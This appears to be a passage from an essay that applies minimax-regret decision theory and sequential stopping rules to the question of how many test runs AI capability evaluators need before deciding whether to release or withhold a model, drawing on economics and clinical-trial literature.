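So far, regret in each state has been an average over the possible test results. Someone worried about catastrophe may care more about the cases where testing misses the danger. One way to focus on them is to replace the average outcome with a quantile, such as the 1% quantile, which marks off roughly the worst 1% of outcomes.

*Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023, revised January 2026) shows that minimax regret can give no guidance. The decision-maker chooses between two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1, after seeing a fixed number of results from each. For any quantile strictly between 0 and 1, every rule has a worst-case regret of 1, the highest possible. Always choosing the same treatment is therefore as good by this criterion as using the data.

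The reason is that a quantile can jump when the probabilities barely change. In one example from Guggenberger and colleagues, the first treatment produces 0 with probability 98.5% and otherwise 1, while the second always produces 0. Someone who chooses between them by tossing a coin gets 0 with probability 99.25%. The 99% quantile is 1 for the first treatment and 0 for the coin toss, so the regret is 1, although the average outcomes differ by only 0.0075. Guggenberger and colleagues prove that for any rule and any sample size, some pair of treatments causes the same problem, even if every outcome is either 0 or 1.

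If the decision-maker already knows the relevant quantile for the existing treatment, minimax regret gives an answer in most cases, but the answer doesn't depend on the data. If the known quantile is above one half, the only optimal rule is to always keep the existing treatment. If it is below one half, always switching is optimal. In the original two-sample problem, every rule has infinite regret if outcomes have no upper limit.

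These results don't rule out quantiles in every setting. Adusumilli reports that almost all of his results on when to stop an experiment still hold for quantile welfare, but his general results are approximations for small sampling costs. Guggenberger and colleagues study finite samples and allow almost any distribution of outcomes. In their simulations, which were limited to 18,564 distributions, a rule that used the data sometimes had the lowest worst-case regret because the set left out the most troublesome distributions.

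The elicitation example has only two states, so a quantile does give an answer there. Suppose the evaluators judge each plan by its 1% quantile. After about 230 attempts, the chance of missing a dangerous model falls below 1%, and the miss no longer affects the quantile. The evaluators stop there whether the loss is 100,000 or 100 billion. They make fewer attempts than they would using the average, even though they were trying to be more careful about catastrophe.

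Guggenberger and colleagues suggest falling back on rules that minimize regret for average outcomes. Two other approaches account for the size of the loss. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes averaging a transformation of regret, such as its square, so that large regrets count for more. As Opocher explains, the average squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret, so this approach also penalizes unpredictability. In the treatment problem, it means treating only a fraction of people unless the evidence is very strong. If the new treatment looks better by one standard error, about 92% of people would get it.

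The other approach, called conditional value at risk, is to average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Combining it with minimax regret is difficult in general, and Guggenberger and colleagues are still working on that problem, but the calculation is easy with only two states. When the chance of a miss is below 1%, averaging over the worst 1% of outcomes multiplies the expected loss from a miss by 100, which has the same effect as setting K to 100.

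| What the evaluators minimize in the worst state | Attempts at L = 100,000 | Loss above which they withhold untested |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average regret | 380 | 8.9 billion |
| Average squared regret | about 600 | 4.2 million |
| Average regret in the worst 1% of outcomes | 610 | 89 million |
| Regret at the 1% quantile | about 230 | none |

If the evaluators square regret or average it over the worst 1% of outcomes, they test more when the loss is moderate and give up on testing sooner as the loss grows. Expected effort still can't exceed 1,000 attempts, because withholding the model has a regret of at most 1,000 even in the worst outcomes. Either approach seems much better than a quantile for someone who cares about tail outcomes, since a quantile ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

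## How many repeated runs are enough to compare a measured ability with a danger threshold?

In the examples so far, a single success proved that the model was dangerous. Many evaluations instead test whether a model succeeds often enough to cross a danger threshold. Suppose a developer withholds any model that completes more than half of its attempts at a certain kind of network attack. A single run proves very little, because a weak model sometimes gets lucky and a strong one sometimes fails, so the evaluators have to run the model many times to estimate its success rate.

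The evaluators make a wrong call if they release a model whose true success rate, r, is above the threshold, t, or withhold one whose r is below t. Suppose the loss from a wrong call is K times the distance between r and t. This K is a loss per unit of success rate and is unrelated to Tetenov's weight. With K = 100,000, a wrong call about a model one percentage point from the threshold causes a loss of 1,000, the same as withholding a safe model in the earlier examples.

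A loss of this shape makes sense if the harm from release grows steadily with the success rate and equals the benefit at the threshold. It fits less well if the harm jumps once the model becomes reliable. The evaluators also fix the number of runs, n, beforehand and don't stop early even if the results look clear.

The simplest rule is to withhold the model if the average of the runs is above the threshold and release it if the average is below. Economists call this an empirical success rule. It doesn't account for the chance that the average is wrong. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, uses maximum regret to evaluate this kind of as-if optimization, in which a decision-maker treats an estimate as the truth.

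### How the worst regret shrinks with more runs

In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) used Hoeffding's 1963 inequality to derive a simple upper limit on the worst regret of empirical success rules. By this inequality, if n outcomes are independent and lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by d or more is at most e^(−2nd²). The same limit applies to the probability that the average falls below its expected value by d or more.

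For one model and a known threshold, the argument is short:

1. If the true rate is a distance d from the threshold, the evaluators make a wrong call only if the average is off by at least d. The probability of this is at most e^(−2nd²).
2. A wrong call costs Kd, so the average regret is at most Kd × e^(−2nd²).
3. This expression is largest when d = 1/(2√n), where it equals K/(2√(en)), or about 0.303K/√n.

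The further a model is from the threshold, the less often the evaluators will misjudge it, but the greater the regret when they do. With 100 runs, a model 20 points from the threshold would mislead them less than once in 2,000 times. A model 0.1 points away would mislead them nearly half the time, but the regret from each wrong call would be only 0.001K. The limit on expected regret is highest for a model 5 points away. Four times as many runs would halve both that distance and the worst regret.

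Manski studied a choice between two treatments, a and b, tested on n_a and n_b patients. The limit for that choice is ½e^(−1/2) × range × √(1/n_a + 1/n_b), where the range is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. A known threshold is like a treatment tested on infinitely many patients, so its term is zero and, when the range is 1, the limit is 0.303/√n.

### Sample sizes for near-optimal decisions

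A rule is ε-optimal if its average result is within ε of the best possible in every state, or equivalently if its worst regret is at most ε. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, proposed choosing the size of a clinical trial so that doctors can follow such a rule afterwards. They published the work in 2016 as *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*. With two treatments and equal groups, Manski's limit guarantees ε-optimality if each group has

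n ≥ (1/2e) × (range/ε)².

They also computed the exact requirement for outcomes that are either success or failure. These are the patients needed per treatment:

| ε | Choosing the treatment with the better average | Choosing by a one-sided 5% test | Sufficient by the general limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 1,840 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 9 |

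A trial with one patient per treatment is enough to meet a regret standard of 0.15, though that standard is very loose. The worst case for such a trial is a pair of treatments with success rates of 75% and 25%. The rule, which tosses a coin to settle ties, then picks the worse treatment a quarter of the time, so the expected regret is a quarter of the 0.5 difference, or 0.125.

Manski and Tetenov give two sufficient conditions for more than two options. With m options, either (1/2e)(m − 1)²(range/ε)² or ln(m) × (range/ε)² observations of each are enough. The first condition requires fewer observations for two or three options, and the second for four or more. An evaluator choosing the best of three scaffolds to within 5 percentage points would need at most 295 runs of each. In a large study of seven drugs for high blood pressure, 81 patients per drug would be enough at ε = 0.15 under a slightly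 sharper version of the second condition, and the study had between 178 and 188 per drug.

Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, applied the idea to a melanoma trial that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with ultrasound monitoring. The investigators assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to monitoring, which gave them an 83% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in three-year survival. They therefore accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference that large. Manski and Tetenov multiplied 0.17 by the 0.05 loss in survival and took the result, 0.0085, as the regret that the investigators had considered acceptable.

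Surgery can also cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, so survival alone doesn't show which option is better for patients. Manski and Tetenov counted lymphedema as a loss of one-fifth of the value of survival, based on a survey of patients. They concluded that 244 patients per group would have been enough, about a quarter of the number enrolled. A similar calculation that leaves out lymphedema gives about 200.

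*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* offers some support from a different method. The case study used data from a finished trial to examine what would have happened with fewer participants. A smaller sample made a statistically significant result less likely but had little effect on whether an economic analysis favored adopting the treatment.

Manski and Tetenov limit their advice to trials that help doctors choose between treatments already in use. They say that when a firm runs a trial to win approval for a product, the analysis may also have to consider the law and the firm's incentives. A developer testing its own model before release is in a similar position, so a release policy shouldn't adopt these small sample sizes directly.

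### Why the answer can be 73, 920 or 19,600 runs

Suppose the evaluators want a worst regret of at most 0.01K for one model and a threshold of 0.5. According to the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, they need about 920 runs. A normal approximation gives about 73, and a conventional power calculation for a difference of 0.01 gives about 19,600. (All three figures are worked examples, not published results.)

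The normal approximation treats the average of the runs as following a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. For a run that either succeeds or fails, σ is at most 0.5. A wrong call then has probability Φ(−d√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by the loss Kd and finding the worst distance gives

worst regret ≈ 0.17Kσ/√n.

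This worst case occurs when the true rate is about 0.75 standard errors from the threshold, where the evaluators are wrong 23% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger number because it overstates the chance of a wrong call. At the distance where its limit on regret is highest, it allows a 61% chance of a wrong call, compared with 16% under the normal approximation. It overstates the worst regret by a factor of about 3.6 and, because regret falls with the square root of n, requires almost 13 times as many runs. Manski and Tetenov note that a more recent inequality could lower the limit by up to 23.5% in large samples, which would still leave it far too high. The 920 runs are a safe choice for anyone who doesn't trust the normal approximation, but they aren't necessary.

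The power calculation answers a different question. It asks how many runs would give a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. The gap between 73 and 19,600 has two causes:

- **The test tolerates one error much more than the other.** Suppose the evaluators withhold the model unless its average is significantly below the threshold. They will then often withhold models that are a little safer than the threshold. This makes the worst regret about six times as high as under the empirical success rule, so they would need about 2,600 runs to bring it down to 0.01K.
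- **The power requirement is strictest where errors are cheap.** If the true difference is 0.01, even a wrong call every time would cost only 0.01K, which the evaluators have already said they can accept. The calculation still insists on being right 80% of the time there, which raises the number from 2,600 to 19,600.

Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, describes the same pattern for two treatments, where a one-sided 5% test needs about 25 times the sample that the empirical success rule does. Manski objects that testing theory gives no reason to fix one error rate at 5% while allowing 10% to 20% for the other. He also says that researchers who want to avoid insignificant results often study only groups large enough for a conventional test. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake by skipping an informative test of 100 runs because they can't do 19,600.

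A power calculation is still appropriate for establishing that a small difference exists, but it is a poor guide to how many runs a release decision needs.

### Exact rules and numerical methods

For two treatments, researchers have found rules that exactly minimize the worst regret in finite samples. Schlag (2006), in *ELEVEN*, found one for outcomes between 0 and 1 and showed that 11 tests in total are enough to limit the error to 5%. This agrees with Manski and Tetenov's table, which lists 6 patients per treatment, or 12 in total, because the twelfth observation doesn't improve the decision. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, explains that only every other observation does. A twelfth result can turn the narrowest lead into a tie, but then either choice is as good as the other. Likewise, when a single model is compared with a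 threshold of exactly 0.5, only every other run improves the decision.

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found that the empirical success rule is often close to the exact minimax-regret rule but can differ considerably when the sample is small or the design is unusual. When outcomes are successes and failures and the groups are equal in size, the two rules are the same, provided ties are split evenly. Evaluators lose very little by using the empirical success rule for a decision based on a few hundred runs.

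Some tasks give partial credit, such as 0.7 for getting most of the way through an attack. The exact method is to convert each score at random into a success or a failure, so that 0.7 becomes a success with probability 0.7, and then apply the rule for successes and failures. This discards information but doesn't increase the worst regret, because the possible states already include models whose every run ends in either complete success or complete failure. Evaluators who know that scores cluster around the middle could do better by using the original scores.

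Evaluators may also want to make separate decisions for different groups of tasks, such as a release rule for each kind of attack. Stoye's 2009 results show that if nobody assumes any connection between the groups, minimax regret bases each group's decision only on that group's data. As the groups become smaller and more numerous, many have no data, and the rule ends up ignoring the evidence. Dividing an evaluation into dozens of categories is therefore a bad idea unless the evaluators assume that performance in one category is related to performance in another.

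Exact formulas aren't available for many other designs, including most with unequal groups. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, approximate the minimax-regret rule by simulating a game. One player chooses the state to maximize regret, and the other chooses the decision rule to minimize it. In each round, each player plays the best response to the average of the other's earlier moves. Over many rounds, the decision-maker's average rule approaches the minimax-regret rule.

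The method does not require calculating the regret of every possible rule in each round. Guggenberger and Huang apply it to groups of unequal size and to tests of several innovations. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* shows that the empirical success rule is optimal in the limit of large samples, so the numerical methods matter most when observations are few or unevenly divided.

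### When each run has a cost

Someone still has to choose ε, and the choice is open to abuse. Tetenov mentions a suspicion that trial planners often pick their "clinically important" difference afterwards, to justify a sample size they had already settled on. If the evaluators can put a value on K and on the cost of a run, c, they can minimize the worst regret directly instead of choosing ε. With the normal approximation, the worst regret including the cost of the runs is

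cn + 0.17Kσ/√n.

One more run costs c and reduces the second term by about 0.085Kσ/n^(3/2). The two are equal when

n = (0.085Kσ/c)^(2/3).

With K = 100,000, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, this gives about 262 runs and a worst regret of 787. The runs make up a third of that regret and the risk of a wrong call the other two-thirds, a split that doesn't depend on the values of K, σ and c. Here are the other sample sizes on the same terms, assuming in each case that the evaluators follow the average:

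| Runs | Where the number comes from | Worst average loss from a wrong call | Worst regret |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 73 | Normal approximation with ε = 0.01 | 995 | 1,068 |
| 262 | Lowest worst regret | 525 | 787 |
| 920 | Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.01 | 280 | 1,200 |
| 19,600 | Power calculation | 61 | 19,661 |

The power calculation's plan is only slightly better than deciding by coin toss without any runs, which has a worst regret of 25,000. But using half or twice the best number of runs raises the worst regret by only 11% to 14%.

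The power is two-thirds because the saving from one more run is proportional to 1/n^(3/2). If K becomes eight times as large, n^(3/2) should also become eight times as large, which takes four times as many runs. Manski and Tetenov find the same power in a related problem, where planners divide a fixed number of patients among groups that may need different treatments. A group eight times as large should get about four times as many patients, so small groups get more than a proportional share.

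Effort therefore grows much faster with the stakes than it did when one success proved danger. In that example, a tenfold increase in the loss raised the number of attempts from 380 to 495, whereas here a tenfold increase in K raises the number of runs from 262 to about 1,220. This happens because the true success rate can be arbitrarily close to the threshold. As the evaluators make more runs, the worst-case rate moves closer to the threshold, where it is harder to detect. If they knew that the true rate was at least 10 points from the threshold, they would need only about 171 runs, and a tenfold increase in K would raise this to about 274.

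So far, releasing a model above the threshold has counted as being just as bad as withholding one equally far below it. Suppose instead that wrongful release is about a hundred times worse, as with L and B in the earlier examples. By Tetenov's table of weights, the evaluators should then release the model only if its average is at least 1.64 standard errors below the threshold. If K is still 100,000 for wrongful withholding, the best number of runs rises to about 760, and they should release only if the average is below about 47%. Making one error a hundred times worse thus less than triples the number of runs, because the evaluators can protect themselves mostly by lowering the cutoff.

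Minimizing expected loss gives a lower number of runs. If the two errors are again equally bad and the evaluators think every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, few models are close enough to the threshold to be misclassified, and the expected loss from a wrong call is about Kσ²/(2n). The best number of runs is then about 112, and it grows only with the square root of K. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* uses a similar Bayesian method for medicine, adding the expected gains of patients in the trial to those of patients treated afterwards.

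The two criteria disagree only mildly in this example. Under the uniform prior, the 262-run plan has an expected regret of about 310, compared with 224 for the 112-run plan. The 112-run plan's worst regret is about 915, so an evaluator with any doubt about the prior should probably choose a number of runs nearer 262. Under maximin, the evaluators would still withhold the model without running it.

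### When many runs share a few tasks

All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent. Hoeffding's proof, and Manski and Tetenov's extension of it, use this assumption to multiply together terms for the separate outcomes. AI evaluations often violate it because evaluators run the same few tasks many times. A model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again, so a second run provides less information than a run on a new task.

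Suppose the evaluators want to know the success rate on a broad class of attacks, and they draw 13 tasks at random from that class and run each of them 20 times. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task. With k runs per task, n runs are worth only

n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 260 runs are worth about 25. The worst average loss from a wrong call is then about 1,700, more than three times what the evaluators would calculate if they treated the runs as independent. More repetition hardly helps. Even with unlimited runs of the same 13 tasks, the evaluators would never have the equivalent of more than 26 independent runs.

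The cautious solution is to average the runs within each task and count each average as a single observation. If the evaluators chose the tasks independently at random, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with n now the number of tasks. The guarantee that required 920 runs then requires 920 tasks, and few evaluation teams could write that many.

The best balance between tasks and repeated runs depends on what a new task costs. If writing one costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.5, the evaluators should run each task about ten times. With the other values unchanged, they would write about nine tasks, and the worst regret would be about 3,100 instead of 787. These figures are rough because nine tasks are too few for the normal approximation to be very accurate. They still suggest that a team with a few heavily repeated tasks should usually spend any extra money on writing another task.

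Repetition is much less of a problem if the threshold refers only to those 13 tasks. The evaluators then don't need to generalize to new tasks, and if the runs of each task are independent, 260 runs are at least as informative as the formulas assume. But a policy's threshold for "network attacks" presumably covers more than those 13 tasks.

Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the tasks, as happened with the software defect in Starace's experiments. A broken tool that affects half the runs can push the average well below the threshold, and repeating the same setup would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong number. More runs would have the same effect with any setup that consistently understates what the model can do.

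## When should testing stop if results are examined as they arrive?

Under the 262-run plan, evaluators finish all 262 runs even if the answer is obvious after 40. If they check each result as it arrives, they can stop early when the model is far from the threshold. They still have to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because someone free to stop at any time can wait until a borderline model's average falls, by chance, on the side of the threshold they prefer.

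In a 2026 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Adusumilli found a stopping rule that minimizes worst-case regret when choosing between two treatments. With small changes, the rule also works for testing one model against a danger threshold.

### The stopping rule for two treatments

The decision-maker wants to adopt whichever treatment has the higher average outcome. The averages, μ₁ and μ₀, are unknown, but the standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀, are known. Each observation costs c. At every point the decision-maker can observe either treatment again or stop and adopt one of them. Regret is the total cost of the observations plus, if the choice is wrong, the difference between μ₁ and μ₀.

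The optimal plan has three parts:

- Observe the treatments in proportion to their standard deviations, so that the more variable one gets more observations. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation.
- Stop when the total number of observations, multiplied by the difference between the two observed averages, reaches (σ₁ + σ₀)γ, where γ is a constant that depends on the costs.
- Adopt the treatment with the higher observed average.

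Neither the allocation nor the boundary changes as the results arrive. The proof works through Wald's game against nature:

1. **Nature's prior.** Nature uses two equally likely states. In one, the averages are σ₁Δ/2 and −σ₀Δ/2, so the first treatment is better. In the other, both signs are the opposite. The number Δ sets how far apart the treatments are.
2. **What to observe.** Between the two states, each treatment's average changes by Δ of its own standard deviations. One observation of either treatment is therefore equally informative, and against this prior it doesn't matter which one the decision-maker observes.
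3. **When to stop.** With only two states, the evidence so far comes down to a single number, the odds of one state against the other. The best plan is to stop when the odds reach a fixed level, as in the problem that Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick solved in 1949. If the odds return to even, the decision-maker is back at the starting position, so there is no reason for the level to change with time.
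4. **Nature's reply.** Under the Neyman allocation, expected regret depends only on the size of the gap between μ₁ and μ₀. Nature can therefore do no better than a two-state prior with the gap at its worst value. Under any other allocation, some pairs of averages would make the regret as large as nature liked.
5. **The balance.** Each side now has one number to choose. With η = (2c/(σ₁ + σ₀))^(1/3), the two choices are best replies to each other when γ = 0.536/η and Δ = 2.196η.

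Under this least favorable prior, the decision-maker adopts the worse treatment about 23.5% of the time. That rate is the same for any cost and any standard deviations, because the worst-case gap between the treatments shrinks as the cost of each observation falls. The errors occur between treatments that are nearly equally good, so the rate is less serious than it may seem. Many methods from computer science instead continue testing until the chance of a correct choice reaches a set level, such as 95%. Adusumilli objects that this can be the wrong goal when the two treatments barely differ.

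The exact result assumes that evidence arrives continuously with normally distributed noise. For separate observations, Adusumilli proves that the plan is optimal in the limit as the cost of each observation becomes small compared with the stakes of the decision. In simulated comparisons of two website layouts, where each visitor either left the site or stayed, the worst regret was very close to the theoretical value.

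### One model and a known threshold

Suppose the evaluators keep track of the model's lead, meaning its successes so far minus the number it would have at the threshold rate. With a threshold of 50%, a model with 60 successes in 100 runs has a lead of 10, and one with 40 has a lead of −10. Two substitutions adapt the theorem to this case. (The adaptation and its figures are a worked example, not a published result.)

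Each run changes the lead by r − t on average, with a standard deviation of σ, where r is the model's true success rate and t is the threshold. Dividing the lead by σ gives a quantity that changes by (r − t)/σ per run on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In the two-treatment problem, the corresponding quantity changes by (μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ₁ + σ₀) on average, with the same standard deviation, so σ takes the place of σ₁ + σ₀.

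A wrong call also costs K times the distance between r and t, where a wrong choice of treatment cost just the difference between the averages. Dividing all the losses by K removes it from the wrong call and turns the cost of a run into c/K. The evaluators should therefore stop when the lead, in either direction, reaches

0.536σ × (Kσ/(2c))^(1/3).

With K = 100,000, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, this is about 7.8. When the threshold is 50%, the lead moves in steps of one half, so they stop at eight. They would withhold a model after 16 straight successes, or after 58 successes in 100 runs if the lead had not reached eight sooner.

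The worst regret is about 663, compared with 787 for the best fixed number of runs. As before, the runs account for a third of it and wrong calls for the rest. The worst case is a model about 1.9 percentage points from the threshold. The next table compares the two plans, counting runs one at a time for the stopping rule and using the normal approximation for the fixed sample:

| Distance from threshold | Average runs before stopping | Chance of a wrong call | Regret with the stopping rule | Regret with 262 fixed runs |
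|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 256 | none | 256 | 262 |
| 2 points | 226 | 22% | 661 | 779 |
| 5 points | 148 | 4% | 341 | 526 |
| 10 points | 80 | 0.2% | 95 | 268 |
| 20 points | 40 | about 1 in a million | 40 | 262 |

The stopping rule is better at every distance from the threshold, and the improvement is greatest for models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Most models evaluators test are probably more than two points from a threshold, so the typical saving should be larger than the 16% reduction in worst regret.

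Adusumilli's 40% reduction compares the number of runs needed for the same rate of wrong calls. At the worst distance, the stopping rule uses about 221 runs on average, and a fixed sample would need about 369 to match its error rate. Evaluators who had to fix the number in advance would choose 262 and accept a few more mistakes, which is why the worst regret falls by less than 40%.

For a given true success rate, a test that stops after 30 runs is exactly as reliable as one that stops after 600. Both stop at a lead of eight. The longer test has more data, but its average lead per run is much smaller.

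If a model is exactly at the threshold, about 11% of tests need more than 500 runs and about 1% need more than 1,000. Evaluators with a limited budget could stop at 1,000 runs regardless and decide based on the average result, which would hardly change the worst regret.

The boundary depends on the threshold as well as on the costs. At a threshold of 10%, σ is about 0.3 and the boundary falls to about four successes. If K becomes ten times as large, the boundary slightly more than doubles, to about 17 at the 50% threshold. The worst regret becomes about 4.6 times as large, because it grows as the two-thirds power of K, as it did for the fixed sample.

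The order of the runs matters too. Suppose the evaluators run their easiest task 20 times before moving on to the next one. A model that always solves it will reach a lead of eight after 16 runs, and the test will end with 12 tasks not yet run. Randomizing the order of all the runs reduces this problem, but it doesn't make repeated runs of the same task independent. The lead will still vary more than the formula assumes, so tests will tend to stop too soon.

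Evaluators also tend to start many runs at once and look at the results together. Adusumilli shows that checking the same boundary after each batch is still nearly optimal if the batches are small compared with the whole test. With batches of 200 in this example, stopping early would gain little.

To compare two models or two scaffolds, evaluators also need the standard deviations, which they rarely know. Adusumilli suggests estimating them from a small, evenly divided first batch. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, warns against relying on such estimates when the first batch is very small. If all of a treatment's early results are the same, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and it gets no further observations. In simulations of two-group designs based on four field experiments, an even split increased the variance of the final estimate by at most 0.84% over the ideal allocation.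 An evaluator comparing two scaffolds should therefore usually just divide the runs evenly.

### What a long run of even results means

A Bayesian with a normal prior would stop at different times. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) studied this problem with an independent normal prior on each treatment's average. Adusumilli explains that the stopping boundary minimizing expected loss under such a prior changes as the test goes on.

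Suppose 2,000 runs have produced 1,004 successes, only four more than half. Under a normal prior, the obvious explanation is that the true success rate is very close to 50%. A wrong decision would then do little harm, and finding out which side of the threshold the model is on would take many more runs. The evaluators should stop testing and choose the side that the average is on.

Under the least favorable prior, the success rate is either about 48.1% or about 51.9%, so a lead near zero means only that chance has hidden the difference so far. The two rates are still almost equally likely, and the next few hundred runs are as informative as the first few hundred were, so the evaluators should keep testing.

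In the worked example, with a broad normal prior centered on the threshold, the Bayesian boundary after many runs is approximately Kσ²/(4cn), or 6,250/n. It falls to about three by the 2,000th run, while the minimax-regret boundary is still eight. Continuing from a lead of four to eight would take about 190 more runs on average, and under the normal prior those runs would reduce the expected loss from a wrong decision by less than 100.

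The Bayesian reasoning is more convincing here. Success rates can take any value, and nobody believes that a model's rate must be one of two values just outside the range where the model would be hard to classify. But following the minimax-regret rule does little harm because evaluators will rarely face this situation. Even for a model exactly at the threshold, the chance that the lead stays below eight for 2,000 runs is less than 1 in 10,000.

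The normal prior also has a weakness, because the stopping boundary depends on which normal prior is chosen. Adusumilli takes the contrast between the two priors as a reason to look for a rule that is robust to the choice of prior. Two evaluators with different normal priors could disagree about whether to stop after the same results, but if they used minimax regret they would only have to agree on K, σ and c.

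### The value of one more study

Evaluators can't always examine results one at a time. They may finish a round of testing, report the results, and then have to ask for money for another round. Epanomeritakis and Viviano's A-value, the break-even cost of a follow-up study, is meant for deciding whether to fund that round.

Suppose the first study gives an estimate X of a policy's benefit, with standard error s, and a follow-up costs c. The plan with the lowest worst regret uses a cutoff τ:

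- If X/s is at least τ, adopt the policy.
- If X/s is at most −τ, reject it.
- If X/s is in between, pay for the follow-up, then adopt the policy if the combined estimate is positive. The more precise study counts for more in the combination.

The cutoff depends on only two ratios, c/s and the follow-up's standard error divided by the first study's. It falls as the follow-up becomes more expensive. If the follow-up costs too much to be worth doing even when the first result favors neither option, the cutoff is zero and the researcher follows the first estimate.

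To find the A-value, the researcher keeps the result fixed and solves for the cost at which the cutoff equals |X|/s. Epanomeritakis and Viviano had to prove that the cutoff always falls as the cost rises, because otherwise there might be no single break-even cost. The proof took some work because the least favorable prior also changes with the cost.

To apply this to the threshold example, suppose the evaluators have made 100 runs and are considering another 100. The standard error is 5 percentage points, which is worth 5,000 when K is 100,000. Solving for the break-even cost gives:

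| Successes in the first 100 runs | Standard errors from the threshold | Break-even cost of another 100 runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 53 or 47 | 0.6 | about 240 |
| 55 or 45 | 1.0 | about 100 |
| 60 or 40 | 2.0 | about 7 |

Another 100 runs cost 100, so the evaluators should do them if the first round gave between 45 and 55 successes. If they could stop after any run, they would continue while the lead was below eight, which after 100 runs means between 42 and 58 successes. This range is wider because they could stop as soon as the result was clear, instead of committing to another 100 runs.

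Researchers usually call a result significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Epanomeritakis and Viviano find that 1.96 is the right cutoff for deciding whether to collect more data if an equally precise follow-up costs only 0.15% of the standard error, or 7% if the follow-up would settle the question completely. In the example, 0.15% of the standard error of 5,000 is 7.5, so the evaluators should insist on 1.96 only if another 100 runs cost 7.5 in total. At the actual cost of 100, the right cutoff is about one standard error.

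The A-value rises with the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could have produced the result, but it also depends on the size of the possible loss. If two studies have the same p-value and their follow-ups are equally precise relative to the originals, their A-values are proportional to their standard errors, because a less precise study can lead to larger mistakes.

This can reverse the order in which a funder would follow up on studies. Among the cash-transfer programs that Epanomeritakis and Viviano examined, one in Kenya had a p-value of 0.377 and one in Bangladesh had a p-value of 0.277, so the Kenyan result was less conclusive. But the standard error in Bangladesh was about ten times as large, and the break-even cost of a follow-up was about $198,000 there, compared with $30,000 in Kenya.

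A funder with a fixed research budget can rank studies by A-value divided by the cost of the follow-up and pay for those at the top. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that, with many studies, this rule's worst-case average regret is close to the lowest possible, even if the studies' effects are unrelated. An AI developer with results on 30 dangerous abilities could choose which evaluations to extend in the same way, as long as it could express the losses in the same units.

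The program with the largest A-value in their data shows a drawback of minimax regret. This program, in Nepal, had an estimated effect of −3.9 with a standard error of 37.3, so the study provided almost no information about the effect. Its break-even cost was about $6.8 million, assuming a $10 million rollout. When the same calculation used a prior fitted to all 42 programs, with a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 2, Nepal ranked near the bottom. A second study with such a large error would be very unlikely to change the mind of someone who trusted the evidence from the other 41 programs. Minimax regret does not use that evidence, and it allows for effects far larger than the fitted prior makes plausible. When comparable evidence exists, spending millions on the Nepal follow-up seems hard to justify.

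Epanomeritakis and Viviano extend the method to several rounds of data collection, with a separate cutoff for each round and a cutoff of zero in the last one. They also allow wrongful adoption and wrongful rejection to have different losses, which would matter for most release decisions.

### Sticking to the plan

Critics object that a minimax-regret plan can be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that people who reapply the criterion partway through may have reason to abandon the plan. Suppose evaluators follow the 380-attempt plan for finding a hidden ability, and all 380 attempts fail. Under the plan, they now release the model. But if they apply minimax regret afresh, releasing the model in the dangerous state still has a regret of 100,000. The failures have made that state very unlikely, but the criterion doesn't use the probabilities of states, so the calculation is the same as before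 and the result is another 380 attempts. Evaluators who recalculated after each round of failures would never release a safe model.

One reply is that evaluators should commit to the plan in advance. Minimax regret ranks complete plans as assessed before any data exist, so the low worst-case regret applies to the whole plan, not to its remaining steps considered separately. Adusumilli points out that regulators already require clinical trials to follow a prespecified design. Epanomeritakis and Viviano add the example of funders that set their approval rules before a study begins, and say that a plan with this kind of commitment need not be dynamically consistent.

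Committing to a stopping rule in advance is a good solution when someone outside the team can enforce it. A developer testing its own model can change the rule whenever a launch date is at risk, and the people who want to change it may sincerely believe the new results justify it. Publishing the rule before the first run would help.

The other answer is that the plan is consistent if the evaluators carry their evidence forward. The optimal plan is a best reply to the least favorable prior, so an evaluator who started with that prior and updated it after each result would agree with the plan at every step. In the threshold example, this evaluator starts with even odds between success rates of 48.1% and 51.9%. When the lead reaches eight, the higher rate has a probability of about 77%, and another run is no longer worth its cost. An evaluator who recalculates from scratch at that point discards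 the evidence from the runs, returns to even odds, and needs a further lead of eight.

Adusumilli formalizes this with a recursive version of worst-case regret. It works backward from the final choice, so the value at each stage includes the worst case for the stages after it. At the start of the test it equals ordinary worst-case regret, and by this measure the original plan remains optimal later on. The construction requires a set of priors in which any worst case for the next step can be combined with any worst case for the steps after it. Adusumilli argues that the set of all possible priors has this property.

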